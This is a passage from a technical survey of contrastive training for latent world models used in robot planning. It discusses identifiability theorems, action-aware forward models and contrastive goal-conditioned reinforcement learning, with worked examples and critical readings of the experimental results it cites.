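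They also give a reason to prefer identifying the action to predicting it with squared error. Suppose the action is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the next latent reveals its size but not its sign. The best prediction is 0 whatever the size, so recording the size in the latent doesn't reduce the average squared error, which stays at 2.5. In the contrastive test, knowing the size rules out half of the possible actions, so recording it improves the score.

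Their success rate averaged 60.8%, compared with 53.9% when the extra term predicted the action with squared error and 55.3% when it compared actions within the batch. All three versions kept the Gaussian regulariser, so this comparison tests the extra term, not protection against collapse. The two contrastive versions also differed in their scoring networks and numbers of candidates, so the test of the three sources is better evidence about the alternatives themselves.

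Negatives can also differ in their outcomes. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes negatives that start from the same inferred state but follow different actions, and others that look alike but have different hidden outcomes, such as whether a grasp was secure. These require outcome labels, which a simulator can supply but a real robot has to estimate.

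### Making the forward model use the action

These action tests train only the encoder, so F can still underuse the action. *AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a forward model that always predicts no change. Its squared error is the average squared movement of the latents, which is small if they mostly describe a static scene. But it predicts the same distance to the goal for every plan, so a planner can't choose between them.

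One way to discourage this is to penalise F for predicting well with the wrong action. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, exchange the action sequences between examples in a batch, run F again, and add the penalty

$$\max(0,\; 0.10 - \text{error with the wrong actions})$$

They had noticed that, early in training, F tended to extrapolate from the current latent and make little use of the action. The penalty was above zero only during the first 10 of 200,000 training steps. They take this to mean that F quickly began to rely on actions, but the penalty compares the error with a fixed number, not with the error under the correct actions. A model that ignored the action and had an error of 0.2 under both correct and incorrect actions would have no penalty, so a zero penalty doesn't prove that F uses the action.

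Their separate tests are more convincing. F gave a real transition a lower error than one with a shuffled action about 98% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary forward models that predicted the state directly. They also used F to reject implausible plans proposed by another model, which raised the average score over 18 standard control tasks from 95.6 to 97.7. They didn't report results without the penalty, so we don't know how much it contributed to this improvement.

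*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) explains that a good result on shuffled actions shows that a model reads its action input, not that it responds correctly. Random actions from other examples may also differ so much from the true one that they are easy to reject. Boylan and Hokamp found that substituting such actions multiplied the original Gaussian-regularised model's prediction error by 152 on PushT and 274 on Cube. Although that model was using the action, training it to identify actions still improved planning on Cube by 12.6 percentage points.

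Shuffled actions can also be too hard to distinguish from the real ones. In one simulation of moving particles, *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) found that 41.5% of action substitutions produced an identical image after one step, because the particles moved by less than a pixel. No model could pass the test on those pairs, and penalising F for making the same prediction for both actions would make it less accurate.

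Qiu and colleagues train F more directly. Their extra networks learn to recover the action from the current latent and F's prediction of the next one, so F is rewarded for predictions that depend on the action. F also predicts the change in the latent instead of the whole next latent. They tested this on Cube, from starting positions where the gripper was not touching the cube.

| Training | Success from difficult starts |
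|---|---|
| Original model | 3.7% |
| Recovering the action | 14.4% |
| Predicting the change | 34.7% |
| Both | 52.0% |

Predicting the change helped more than recovering the action, but combining them worked best. The original model had the lowest prediction error of the versions compared but the worst success rate, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have been a mistake. The errors aren't strictly comparable, though, because each version measured error in its own latent space. On a real robot arm with a frozen encoder, the combined method picked up and placed an object in 32 of 45 trials, compared with 19 of 45 for the existing model from Assran and colleagues. The order of the trials wasn't randomised, and the robot received separate goal images for grasping, moving and placing the object.

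## When does contrastive training recover the true dynamics?

Contrastive training provably recovers the true dynamics if several conditions all hold. Noise must spread out the outcome of every transition, the critic must have the same shape as that noise, and the score must correct for how common each negative is. Training must also reach the exact optimum on unlimited data. The forward model is then faithful, and the latents describe the true state in different coordinates. Experiments on simulated linear systems agree closely with this result. On a chaotic system, the encoder still worked, but the forward model did no better than assuming that nothing changes. The proof doesn't cover actions, and their effects can be recovered only if the robot sometimes acts differently in the same state.

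### A theorem for noisy systems

González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, considered a system with a hidden state x. At each step, the next state is

$$x' = m(x) + \text{noise}$$

and a sensor turns each state into an observation, such as an image. The learner sees only the observations. It trains an encoder and a forward model together on the contrastive score, with next latents as negatives. If μ is F's prediction and q is the density of the negatives, the critic is

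$$f(z', c) = -|\mu - z'|^2 - \ln q(z')$$

They call this method dynamics contrastive learning. Their theorem assumes that

- the dynamics are invertible, so no two states have the same mean next state;
- the observations are injective, meaning that two different states never produce the same observation;
- the noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, equally strong everywhere, and present in every direction of the state;
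- the latent has as many coordinates as the state;
- the critic uses the squared distance, with no adjustable width;
- the critic includes the correction ln q(z′);
- the data are unlimited, and training reaches the global optimum.

There is then an invertible matrix L and a vector b such that

$$\text{latent} = Lx + b, \qquad \mu = L\,m(x) + b$$

Multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector is called an affine change of coordinates. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example, with L = 1.8 and b = 32. Suppose a cooling object's Celsius temperature halves every hour. In Fahrenheit, the rule is to halve the temperature and add 16. The two rules have different formulas but give the same physical temperature at every future hour.

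A rollout also stays correct in the new coordinates, because the latents and the predictions change in the same way. The dot-product critics described earlier do not guarantee this, because they allow the predictions to change differently from the latents.

Distances can still change, because the theorem shows that L measures each direction of the state in units of its noise. If a block's position has noise of 1 mm and its angle has noise of 5 degrees, a planner using latent distance treats an error of 10 mm and an error of 50 degrees as equally bad. F would be faithful, but the programmer might want to weight the two errors differently.

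### How noise sets the scale

When the state is a single number, the proof takes only a few lines. Let s be the width of the noise, r(x) the latent for state x, and μ(x) the prediction from x. The optimal critic is the density ratio, up to a factor that depends on the context, and the correction cancels q. The best score therefore requires

$$(\mu(x) - r(x'))^2 = \frac{(m(x) - x')^2}{2s^2} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

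for every x and x′. Write this equation for two current states with the same next state, and subtract one from the other. The squares of r(x′) and x′ cancel, leaving

$$2\,\big(\mu(x_1) - \mu(x_2)\big)\, r(x') = \frac{m(x_1) - m(x_2)}{s^2}\, x' + \text{constant}$$

So r(x′) must be a straight-line function, Lx′ + b. Substituting this into the first equation and comparing the x′² terms gives L² = 1/(2s²). Comparing the x′ terms gives μ(x) = L m(x) + b. (The paper's formula for L omits the factor of 2, which comes from the exponent of the Gaussian density.)

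The critic, exp(−|μ − z′|²), is shaped like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The encoder must scale the state by a factor L that gives the noise the same standard deviation. If the noise's original standard deviation, s, is 0.01, L is about 71.

This is consistent with PC3's counterexample, because the encoder there could not change. In the earlier table of Gaussian models, fixing F's width at 1 when the true width was 0.1 forced F to predict ±100 for next latents near ±1. A trainable encoder can instead stretch the latents tenfold. The noise then has width 1, the next latents lie near ±10, and ±10 is the correct prediction.

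A free encoder alone does not guarantee that training recovers the true dynamics. With negative contexts and only two true means, the stretched solution ties with the exaggerated one. In the theorem, comparing the x′² terms breaks the tie. This works because the correction for q removes the unknown factor that depends on the next latent and could otherwise absorb x′², and because noise spreads x′ over a continuous region, so x′² varies. In PC3's example, x′ is always 1 or −1, so x′² is constant.

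The noise has to come from the environment, or at least enter before the encoder. PC3 adds fixed-size noise to the latents after encoding, so the encoder can reduce the noise's relative effect by stretching the latents. This may be why the latents became so long when Shu and colleagues removed the likelihood term but kept the noise.

Each of the failures described earlier breaks at least one assumption.

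| Failure | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| PC3's example with two transitions | Noise spreads out the next state |
| Exaggerated predictions when the true means have equal length | The negatives are next latents, with a correction for their density |
| Probability placed where no data fall | The critic is a single squared distance |
| Predictions and latents in different units | The critic is a squared distance, not a dot product |
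| An encoder that records only objects that never move | Noise affects every direction of the state |
| Nearly optimal scores with very different vectors | Training reaches the exact optimum |

Other assumptions can fail in robotics. If a robot pushes a block against a wall from several starting points, the block ends in the same place each time, so the dynamics aren't invertible. A single image doesn't show velocity, so the mapping from states to observations isn't injective.

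The density correction seems to matter least. González Laiz and colleagues needed it for their proof, but dropping it did not harm their results on dynamical systems. This may be because, by the formula given earlier for Gaussian negatives, predictions made without the correction overshoot only by the ratio of the critic's variance to the variance of all the latents. If the standard deviation of the noise is a hundredth of that of the latents, the overshoot is about 0.01%.

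### Tests on simulated systems

To test the theorem, González Laiz and colleagues simulated systems with known states and passed the states through a random neural network to produce 50-dimensional observations. They compared their method with ordinary contrastive training, which has no dynamics model and in effect predicts that the next latent equals the current one. The theorem implies that this baseline cannot recover the state unless the state changes only through noise.

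The first system was linear. Its three-dimensional state rotated by about 5 degrees per step around several axes, with a little noise. Latent R² is the percentage of the variation in the true state that a linear readout of the latents explains. It was 99.0% with a learned linear dynamics model, 99.5% with the true dynamics, and 73.6% for a baseline with no dynamics model. The learned rotation matrix was also close to the true one after the change of coordinates, with an error of 0.008. A matrix fitted afterwards to the baseline's latents had an error of 0.212.

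The other two systems were harder. One switched at random between several linear rules, and the other was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos in which small differences between starting points grow quickly. For both, the dynamics model was a set of matrices, up to 200 of them for the Lorenz system. The prediction scores below are also R² values, so a negative score is worse than always predicting the average.

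| Measure | Switching system | Lorenz system |
|---|---|---|
| Latent R², no dynamics model | 76.8% | 41.0% |
| Latent R², with dynamics model | 99.5% | 94.1% |
| One-step prediction | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| One-step prediction, assuming no change | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Ten-step prediction | 95.5% | 34.5% |
| Ten-step prediction, assuming no change | −124.7% | 55.8% |

For the Lorenz system, the learned model has a one-step score of 93.9%, but the state changes so little in one step that assuming no change does almost as well. Over ten steps, the model does worse than that assumption. González Laiz and colleagues acknowledge that it "did not meaningfully outperform an identity model". The latents were good, but F, which a planner needs, was not. This failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because a collection of matrices can only approximate the Lorenz equations. But it means the evidence for recovering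 dynamics comes from systems that are linear or piecewise linear.

In the switching result, the model chooses whichever of its matrices best predicts the next latent, so its prediction depends on already having that latent. That is reasonable for analysing a recording, but a planner doesn't have the next latent and would need another way to choose a matrix.

Contrastive training can work even when no single observation reveals the whole state, if the encoder receives several successive observations. In one test, each observation depended on only one combination of the six state coordinates, and latent R² was 16% when the encoder received a single observation. It rose to 66% with six successive observations and 99% with 100. When the observations were also nonlinear, the best result was 86%. PC3 gives its encoder two frames of the pendulum for the same reason.

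Noise can also make a dynamics model unnecessary for recovering the latents. When noise was large compared with the systematic change in each step, the baseline, which assumes no change, recovered the Lorenz state with an R² of 99.7%. Its assumption was nearly correct because most of the movement was random. Contrastive methods with no dynamics model can therefore learn good latents from some data, but they don't provide a forward model that a robot could plan with.

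Another experiment added a control input, which plays the role of an action, to the linear system. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but latent R² was still 98.7% when the input was a simple step and 98.1% when it was more complex. Models that never received the control input did about as well, at 98.4% and 98.3%. The experiment therefore shows that control inputs need not disrupt learning, but it doesn't show that the model learned how they affect the system.

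### Three moving balls

Aitchison and Ganev's test with moving balls shows how much the critic's shape matters. They generated a 900-frame video of three balls bouncing around a square, each moving by its own diameter between frames. The encoder was a small network that produced three maps of each image and output each map's centre of mass, giving six numbers. They trained it to match each frame to the next one in batches of 30 pairs, then fitted a linear readout to see whether the six numbers contained the balls' positions.

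With the usual critic, a dot product through a learned matrix, the readout failed to recover the positions. With a Gaussian critic, it succeeded:

$$f(z', z) = -\frac{|z' - z|^2}{2\theta^2}$$

Here θ is a single learned width. Balls move little between frames, and this critic is highest when z′ is close to z. The dot product instead keeps rising as z′ moves further out in the favoured direction, so the corresponding prediction is a latent as far away as possible.

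This experiment tests only the encoder. The Gaussian critic contains no dynamics model, and used as a forward model, it would predict that every ball stays where it is. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so that is a sensible guess, which probably explains why the positions could be recovered without a dynamics model. The encoder also had a large advantage, because its architecture could hardly output anything except positions.

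### Recovery without negatives

Some methods recover the state without comparing samples at all. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give successive observations similar latents, and prevents collapse with the same regulariser as Maes and colleagues, which pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that the best possible encoder recovers the true state up to a rotation or reflection, provided that the state is itself Gaussian and each of its coordinates follows

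$$x' = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \times \text{noise}$$

with the same ρ between 0 and 1.

Encoding the state nonlinearly makes the latents harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a coordinate of the state has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. The correlation is only 0.9², or 0.81, for the coordinate's square, and 0.9³, or 0.73, for the cubic part of a function. An encoder that mixes any nonlinear part into its output therefore gives successive observations less similar latents than one that outputs the coordinates themselves.

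A rotation preserves all distances, so a planner that measures the distance to a goal gets the same plan as it would with the true state. The contrastive theorem's change of coordinates is worse for planning because it rescales each direction by its noise. Here, the overall spread of the latents sets the scale instead.

The guarantee of linear recovery depends on a strong assumption about the data. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among systems with independent coordinates and additive noise, only Gaussian states guarantee linear recovery. In a test with images of a two-joint arm, latent R² reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian. When the images came from a trained agent's movements, a linear map from the true angles to the latents never explained more than half of the variation. Recorded robot data are more like the second case, because a robot that pursues goals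 does not visit its states in a Gaussian pattern.

Klindt and colleagues also compared the regulariser with InfoNCE on simulated Gaussian states. The regulariser kept R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 dimensions. InfoNCE reached 0.95 with two dimensions and 0.9999 with 16, but only 0.65 with 64 and 0.73 with 2,048. They attribute the decline to the critic's fixed width, not to a limit on what InfoNCE can identify. González Laiz and colleagues found that higher-dimensional states needed around 65,000 negative samples, so the number of negatives may also matter.

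This theorem is even less informative about actions than the contrastive one. LeJEPA has no forward model, and the theorem's only dynamics are a steady drift towards zero at rate ρ. Klindt and colleagues write that the transition for each action "must still be learned".

### What the data must show about actions

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extended this theory to systems with actions, where

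$$x' = Ax + Ba + \text{noise}$$

and a is the action. Like Maes and colleagues, they train F on squared prediction error and require the latents to be Gaussian. They proved that the best encoder and forward model recover the state, A and B up to one rotation or reflection if two conditions hold.

The first condition concerns the encoder. In each direction of the next state, some share of the variance is predictable from the current state and action. The smallest of these shares must exceed the square of the largest. If the largest is 0.9, the smallest must exceed 0.81, so 0.85 is enough but 0.7 is not. When the condition fails, a curved function of the most predictable direction could be more predictable than the least predictable direction itself. In the experiments, errors changed smoothly across this boundary, so recovery did not suddenly fail there.

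The second condition is that the action must vary in every direction even when the state is the same. Suppose the true rule is x′ = 0.5x + 0.3a plus noise, and the robot always chooses a = x. Every transition in the data then fits x′ = 0.8x plus noise. A forward model that predicts 0.8x whatever the action is would fit the data as well as the true rule but be useless for planning, and the mistake would remain undetectable however much data was collected this way. Negative samples can't help because the problem is in the transitions, so contrastive training needs this condition as much as likelihood training does.

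A little variation satisfies the condition but may not be enough in practice. If the robot adds random noise of width σ to its usual action, an error in F's response to that noise contributes to the error on the training data only in proportion to σ². When a planner tries actions with a spread of 1, the error counts in full. Zhang and colleagues show that the error on such actions can be 1/σ² times the error on the training data, or 100 times when σ = 0.1.

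They tested this by varying σ while keeping the overall spread of the actions constant. With σ = 0, F predicted the robot's usual actions accurately and other actions badly. As σ grew, the errors in both A and B fell, and the planner's chosen actions ended closer to the goal. The encoder was accurate throughout, so the improvement came from F. These systems were linear, and the observations always revealed the full state, so a real robot would probably need more varied data.

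The result separates two reasons why a model might ignore actions. If the negatives are easy, learning the effects of actions from the data adds little to the contrastive score, and harder negatives can make the model learn them. If the state always determines the action, the data can't show the action's effect separately from the state's, so the robot has to collect new data.

### Does contrastive learning identify a dynamical law?

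Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* that contrastive methods "lack an explicit identification of the dynamical law of latent states". They were referring to the method of van den Oord and colleagues and to CEBRA, a method for analysing brain recordings.

This is a fair description of CEBRA, which has no dynamics model. The version of CEBRA that González Laiz and colleagues used as a baseline failed whenever the systematic changes were larger than the noise. It is less clear whether the description fits the method of van den Oord and colleagues. González Laiz and colleagues say that their theorem applies to that method, but its dot-product critic violates the theorem's assumption of a squared distance, and its predictions can be in different units from the latents. In a separate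 experiment, a dot product recovered a linear system's state when every latent had length 1 and the noise had a matching shape. Without those restrictions, the remark by Rosinski and colleagues holds for both methods.

Contrastive training with an explicit dynamics model can identify the true dynamics in theory, and has done so in simulations of linear systems. But the Lorenz result gives little reason to expect success in practice when the dynamics are nonlinear. González Laiz and colleagues also tried their method on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching a film. Adding a linear dynamics model made the latents more consistent between training runs, especially when the model had to match observations further apart in time. But nobody knows the true dynamics of those recordings, and different runs could have learned similar latents that were all wrong.

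Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who co-authored the theorem, have since questioned how far such theory describes working systems. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), they tested DreamerV3 (a recent version of Dreamer), TD-MPC2 (a successor to the method of Hansen and colleagues) and the model of Maes and colleagues on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-joint arm. They compared each model's rollouts with the latents it produced from the real observations, and checked whether the latents contained the full physical state. They concluded that none of the models solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully.

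None of the three learns by contrastive training, so this doesn't test the contrastive theorem directly. It is more relevant to the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, which covers the regulariser that the model of Maes and colleagues uses. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the theories' assumptions may not hold for these systems, or that the software may not match the theory closely enough. Models that learned from images had particular trouble estimating velocity and learning dynamics through a nonlinear view of the state.

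## When are relative scores enough for choosing actions?

Relative scores are enough when a controller only compares actions for one fixed goal and never feeds the model's predictions back into it. Such a controller only has to pick the action that makes the goal most likely. A critic trained with negative contexts ranks actions correctly if the training data cover the goal, but one trained with negative goals can rank them wrongly unless training adds a correction. Simulated robots have learned to cross mazes and stack cubes using contrastive critics without a forward model. Contrastive training can also produce a good encoder even if the forward model trained alongside it is useless for rollouts.

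### Ranking actions for a fixed goal

Suppose the robot can reach the goal in one step. Let z be the current latent, u an action and g the goal latent. The best action is the one with the highest p(g | z, u).

With negative contexts, the optimal critics, derived earlier, are

$$\exp f(g, z, u) = a(g)\; p(g \mid z, u)$$

The unknown factor a(g) is the same for every action because the goal is fixed, so it can't change their order.

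With negative goals, the optimal critics are

$$\exp f(g, z, u) = b(z, u)\; \frac{p(g \mid z, u)}{q(g)}$$

The goal is again fixed, so dividing by q(g) doesn't change how the actions rank. But b can differ between actions. The next table adds a second action to the earlier block-pushing example. The critic's values for the hard push are all twice the ratio p/q, which the matching test permits.

| What the block does | Frequency in the data | Probability, gentle push | Probability, hard push | Critic, gentle push | Critic, hard push |
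|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Slides | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Tips over | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 20.0 |

If the goal is for the block to slide, the gentle push is better (0.40 versus 0.30). The critic gives the hard push the higher value, although that push tips the block over half the time. PC3's negative contexts are therefore safer for ranking actions, even though they allow F to make such large errors in a rollout.

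The earlier model that predicts ±100 instead of ±1 illustrates this. Let the goal latent be 1, which is 99 away from one prediction and 101 from the other. F has width 1, so the difference between its log-densities at the goal is

$$\frac{101^2 - 99^2}{2} = 200 \text{ nats}$$

The true dynamics, with means of ±1 and width 0.1, also give a margin of 2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 200 nats. F therefore ranks the two contexts correctly and gives the correct margin between them.

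However, the controller has to use F's density at the goal rather than its mean prediction. If F puts the same fraction of its probability in regions without data for every action, ranking the actions by their density at a goal within the data still gives the correct order. But the misplaced probability can shift the mean more for one action than for another, so a planner that picks the action whose mean is closest to the goal may choose the wrong one.

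The goal must lie where there are data, because the test never evaluates the critic anywhere else. If the goal is a photograph of the block in a place it has never been, the critic could rank the actions in any order. The candidate actions must also have occurred in similar states. The scores cannot be used to tell which of two goals is easier to reach, since a(g) may differ between them.

### From one step to many

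Most goals are more than one step away. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore builds its true pairs by matching each state and action with a state a random number of steps later in the same recording, rather than with the next state. The number of steps follows a geometric distribution, with an average of 100 for the usual setting of γ = 0.99.

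The critic then estimates how likely the robot is to be at the goal at such a random later time. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this probability equals the action's Q-value if the reward is the chance of reaching the goal at the next step. The Q-value is the standard measure in reinforcement learning of the future reward an action leads to. A second network, the policy, learns to output the action with the highest critic value. This method, called contrastive reinforcement learning, involves no rollout. *PRTS* (2026) describes its contrastive critic as estimating "relative Q-values", which is accurate if the unknown factor doesn't depend on the action.

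Eysenbach and colleagues compared their contrastive method with a baseline that learns the whole distribution over future states and reads off the probability of the goal. The baseline did better on a maze task in which the goal was a position with two coordinates. On a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, they varied the number of coordinates in the goal from one to seven, and the contrastive method did better when there were four or more. A normalised density has to account for every coordinate of the future state, while a critic only has to distinguish likely futures from unlikely ones.

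The critic also scores each action as if the robot would then behave as it did in the data, where it was often pursuing other goals. An action that would be excellent with a better follow-up can therefore score badly. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the policy improves if training discards recordings that would have been much more or less likely had the robot been pursuing the goal it actually reached. In their experiments, this step could make performance worse, so they left it out.

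### Removing the factor that depends on the action

Their main method avoids the unknown factor by classifying each pair separately as true or false, which makes the optimal critic exactly ln(p/q). For a version based on InfoNCE with negative goals, they added a penalty:

$$\left(\ln \sum_{j} \exp f(g_j, z, u)\right)^2$$

The sum runs over random goals from the data. Replacing it with an average changes only a constant shared by all actions and makes the effect easy to see in the table. The gentle push's critic values, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, average 1, so the penalty is zero. The hard push's values average 2, so the penalty is (ln 2)², or 0.48. Halving the hard push's values removes the penalty and restores the correct order. The contrastive score is the same for any b, so this correction doesn't worsen it, and a weight of 0.01 on the penalty was enough in the paper's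 experiments.

Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, also built their goal-reaching method on InfoNCE. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, used both directions at once, adding the score with negative goals to the score with negative contexts. An optimal critic for the sum has to satisfy both of the formulas above, so

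$$a(g) = \frac{b(z, u)}{q(g)}$$

for every goal, state and action. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so b can't either. In fact, b must be a single constant, and the critic is the ratio p/q up to that constant.

In theory, this makes the penalty unnecessary. Bortkiewicz and colleagues still call it essential, because InfoNCE performs much worse without it. They compared ten contrastive objectives and found little difference between the variants of InfoNCE. But they used the penalty with all ten, so the comparison doesn't show how much the direction of the negatives matters without it. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only negative contexts and also keeps the penalty.

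In practice, a critic that falls short of the exact optimum can have the safe kind of factor and still rank actions badly, because it has learned too little about them. When the negatives are easy, training mainly rewards the critic for recognising where the robot is, but ranking actions from the same state depends on the small remaining part of the score.

### How well it works

Network depth can strongly affect how well contrastive agents perform. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents in simulation with up to 1,024 layers instead of the usual four or so. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance 2 to 5 times on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times in long mazes, and more than 50 times on humanoid tasks. In one maze, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with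 a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the path through the maze.

Another experiment tested whether a larger network can make up for poor data. One agent collected all the experience, and two others, one with a deep network and one with a shallow network, learned from it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow and explored little, both learners did badly. This fits the condition that goals and actions must occur in the data. In preliminary tests on fixed datasets, where the agent can't collect more data, extra depth brought little benefit.

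Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found another way the ranking can go wrong. Contrastive agents draw their true goals only from states the robot reached before it fell or crashed. If one action leads to a fall after 10 steps and another keeps the robot upright for 300, training draws goals from both recordings as if they counted equally. With γ = 0.99, the chance that a later time drawn at random comes before the fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, for the first action and about 95% for the second. The critic leaves out this factor, even though it depends on the action. Switching to negative contexts would not help, because the true pairs would still leave out the failures.

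They trained a small network to estimate the missing probability and added its logarithm to the critic's value when training the policy. They also gave short recordings less weight when training the critic. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent at the goal.

| Task | Original method | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, open ground | 276.8 | 684.0 |
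| Humanoid, open ground | 22.2 | 266.4 |
| Humanoid, large course with pitfalls | 8.2 | 474.1 |

In a separate test on the humanoid with smaller networks, adding only the logarithm raised time at the goal from 13.8 steps to 288.7, while adding only the new weights raised it to 28.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the logarithm, which restores a factor that depends on the action. The corrected agents spent more time at the goal in all twelve tasks, although they reached it in fewer episodes in five of them.

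Ranking actions directly may not be enough for very long tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated agent to build towers of up to eight cubes, or five with a gripper, without rewards or demonstrations. Their action critic uses negative contexts, so its unknown factor depends only on the goal. The agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower without intermediate goals. When given them, their method was the only one tested that succeeded on every stacking task with a gripper.

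The intermediate goals come from a second critic, trained in both directions, which compares pairs of states:

$$f(s, s^+) = \psi(s)^{\top} R\, \psi(s^+)$$

Here ψ is an encoder whose outputs all have length 1, and R is a learned rotation. Applying the reverse rotation to a state's latent gives the expected direction of a later state's latent. Applying it repeatedly gives predictions further ahead, which the agent uses to decide how many intermediate goals it needs and where to put them.

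This is close to a rollout, since each rotation acts on the result of the one before. But a rotation can't change a vector's length, so the predictions can't grow from step to step as they did on the turntable. The derivation also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the latents cover the sphere evenly. When Park and colleagues fixed R to the identity instead of learning it, the critic gave the same value to a pair of states in either order, and the agent failed to learn.

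The method does compare different goals in one step, where the agent pursues the furthest intermediate goal whose action-critic value is above a threshold. A factor that depends on the goal could therefore affect the choice. Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4 gave broadly similar results except on the eight-cube tower, where 0.4 worked best. All these experiments used simulated robots that received the exact state instead of camera images.

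### A good encoder without a good forward model

Contrastive training can also be useful if we keep the encoder and throw F away. This is what Shu and colleagues' Lemma 1, mentioned earlier, justifies. It considers predictions of the next image x′ from the current image x and action u that have the form

$$\text{prediction}(x' \mid x, u) \;\propto\; \psi_1(x')\;\psi_2\big(E(x'), E(x), u\big)$$

The first function can use the whole next image, but only the second can connect it to the present, and it has access only to the latents. The lemma says that the best prediction of this form has an average KL divergence from the truth of at most

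$$I(X'; X, U) - I(Z'; Z, U)$$

where I is mutual information, and the capital letters stand for the images, latents and action.

To see why, let ψ₁ be p(x′), the frequency of the next image, and let ψ₂ be p(z′ | z, u)/p(z′). Their product already sums to 1 over all next images. Its KL divergence from the truth is the average of

$$\ln \frac{p(x' \mid x, u)}{p(x')} - \ln \frac{p(z' \mid z, u)}{p(z')}$$

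and the averages of these two terms are the two mutual informations. The best prediction can't be worse than this one. If the images share 3 nats of information and the latents share 2.8, the encoder has cost at most 0.2 nats.

The argument doesn't involve F. The contrastive score is a lower bound with any critic, so a score of 2.8 nats would give the same guarantee about the encoder even if the critic were an F that predicts 100 instead of 1. In the pendulum experiment, the frozen encoder likewise supported both a good F and a poor one.

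An encoder that preserves predictive information may still lose what the robot needs to choose its actions, depending on which information the objective measures. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls a representation sufficient if an agent can learn and express the best policy using it in place of the full state. It proves that maximising the information that the current latent and action together carry about the next latent, which is the quantity in Lemma 1, gives a sufficient representation. Two other popular objectives can fail. One measures only the information between successive latents, leaving out the action, and the other measures the information that the latents carry about the action.

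An encoder trained without the action can miss information needed to choose one. For example, a robot starts in a red or a blue room, chosen at random. In the red room, the left door leads to the goal and the right door to a pit. In the blue room, the doors are swapped. If the robot chose doors at random while collecting data, it reached the goal half the time from either room. The colour alone then carries no information about the outcome, so recording it doesn't improve the objective of an encoder trained without the action. Together, the colour and the action determine the outcome and carry ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about it, but a robot that doesn't know the colour can only guess which door leads to the goal.

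The objective based on information about the action can discard information the robot needs about things it doesn't influence, such as where a falling object will land. Action-identification training has the same weakness, as described earlier.

The positive result applies only to the mutual information itself. An encoder can nearly maximise the contrastive score while omitting information the policy needs.

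In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum and colleagues (2018) trained latents contrastively but did not plan with the forward model that training also produced. They used the latents to express goals in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a high-level policy sets intermediate goals and a low-level policy tries to reach them. They related the performance lost by using latent goals to a representation-learning objective, and the resulting method did well on a range of simulated control tasks.

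Shu and colleagues conjecture that this F was not used for planning because it may have been inaccurate, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the method did not need F once the encoder was trained, so the decision not to plan with F is weak evidence that it was inaccurate.

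## What makes the forward model accurate, and is that enough for planning?

Adding the likelihood term to the contrastive score makes the forward model accurate, because the likelihood term falls when F's predictions miss the latents that occur. But training can also raise this term by shrinking all the latents towards one point. To prevent this, PC3 adds noise to the latents, while models from 2026 train the forward model on prediction error and use a separate term to keep the latents informative. An accurate forward model is still not enough for planning, because the distance between latents can mislead the planner, the search can miss every good plan, and small prediction errors can reverse the ranking of two plans.

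### Adding the likelihood term

PC3 trains E and F to maximise

$$\lambda_1 \times \text{contrastive score} + \lambda_2 \times \text{likelihood term} - \lambda_3 \times \text{curvature penalty}$$

where the λs are fixed weights. The likelihood term restores what the contrastive score leaves out, which is how much probability F assigns, over all contexts together, to the next latents that occur.

For a fixed encoder, even a small weight on the likelihood term breaks ties. In the earlier family of Gaussian models with equal contrastive scores, the likelihood term is 0.88 for the model that correctly predicts ±1 and −112 for the one that predicts ±4. With a weight of 0.01 on this term, the correct model scores more than 1 nat higher.

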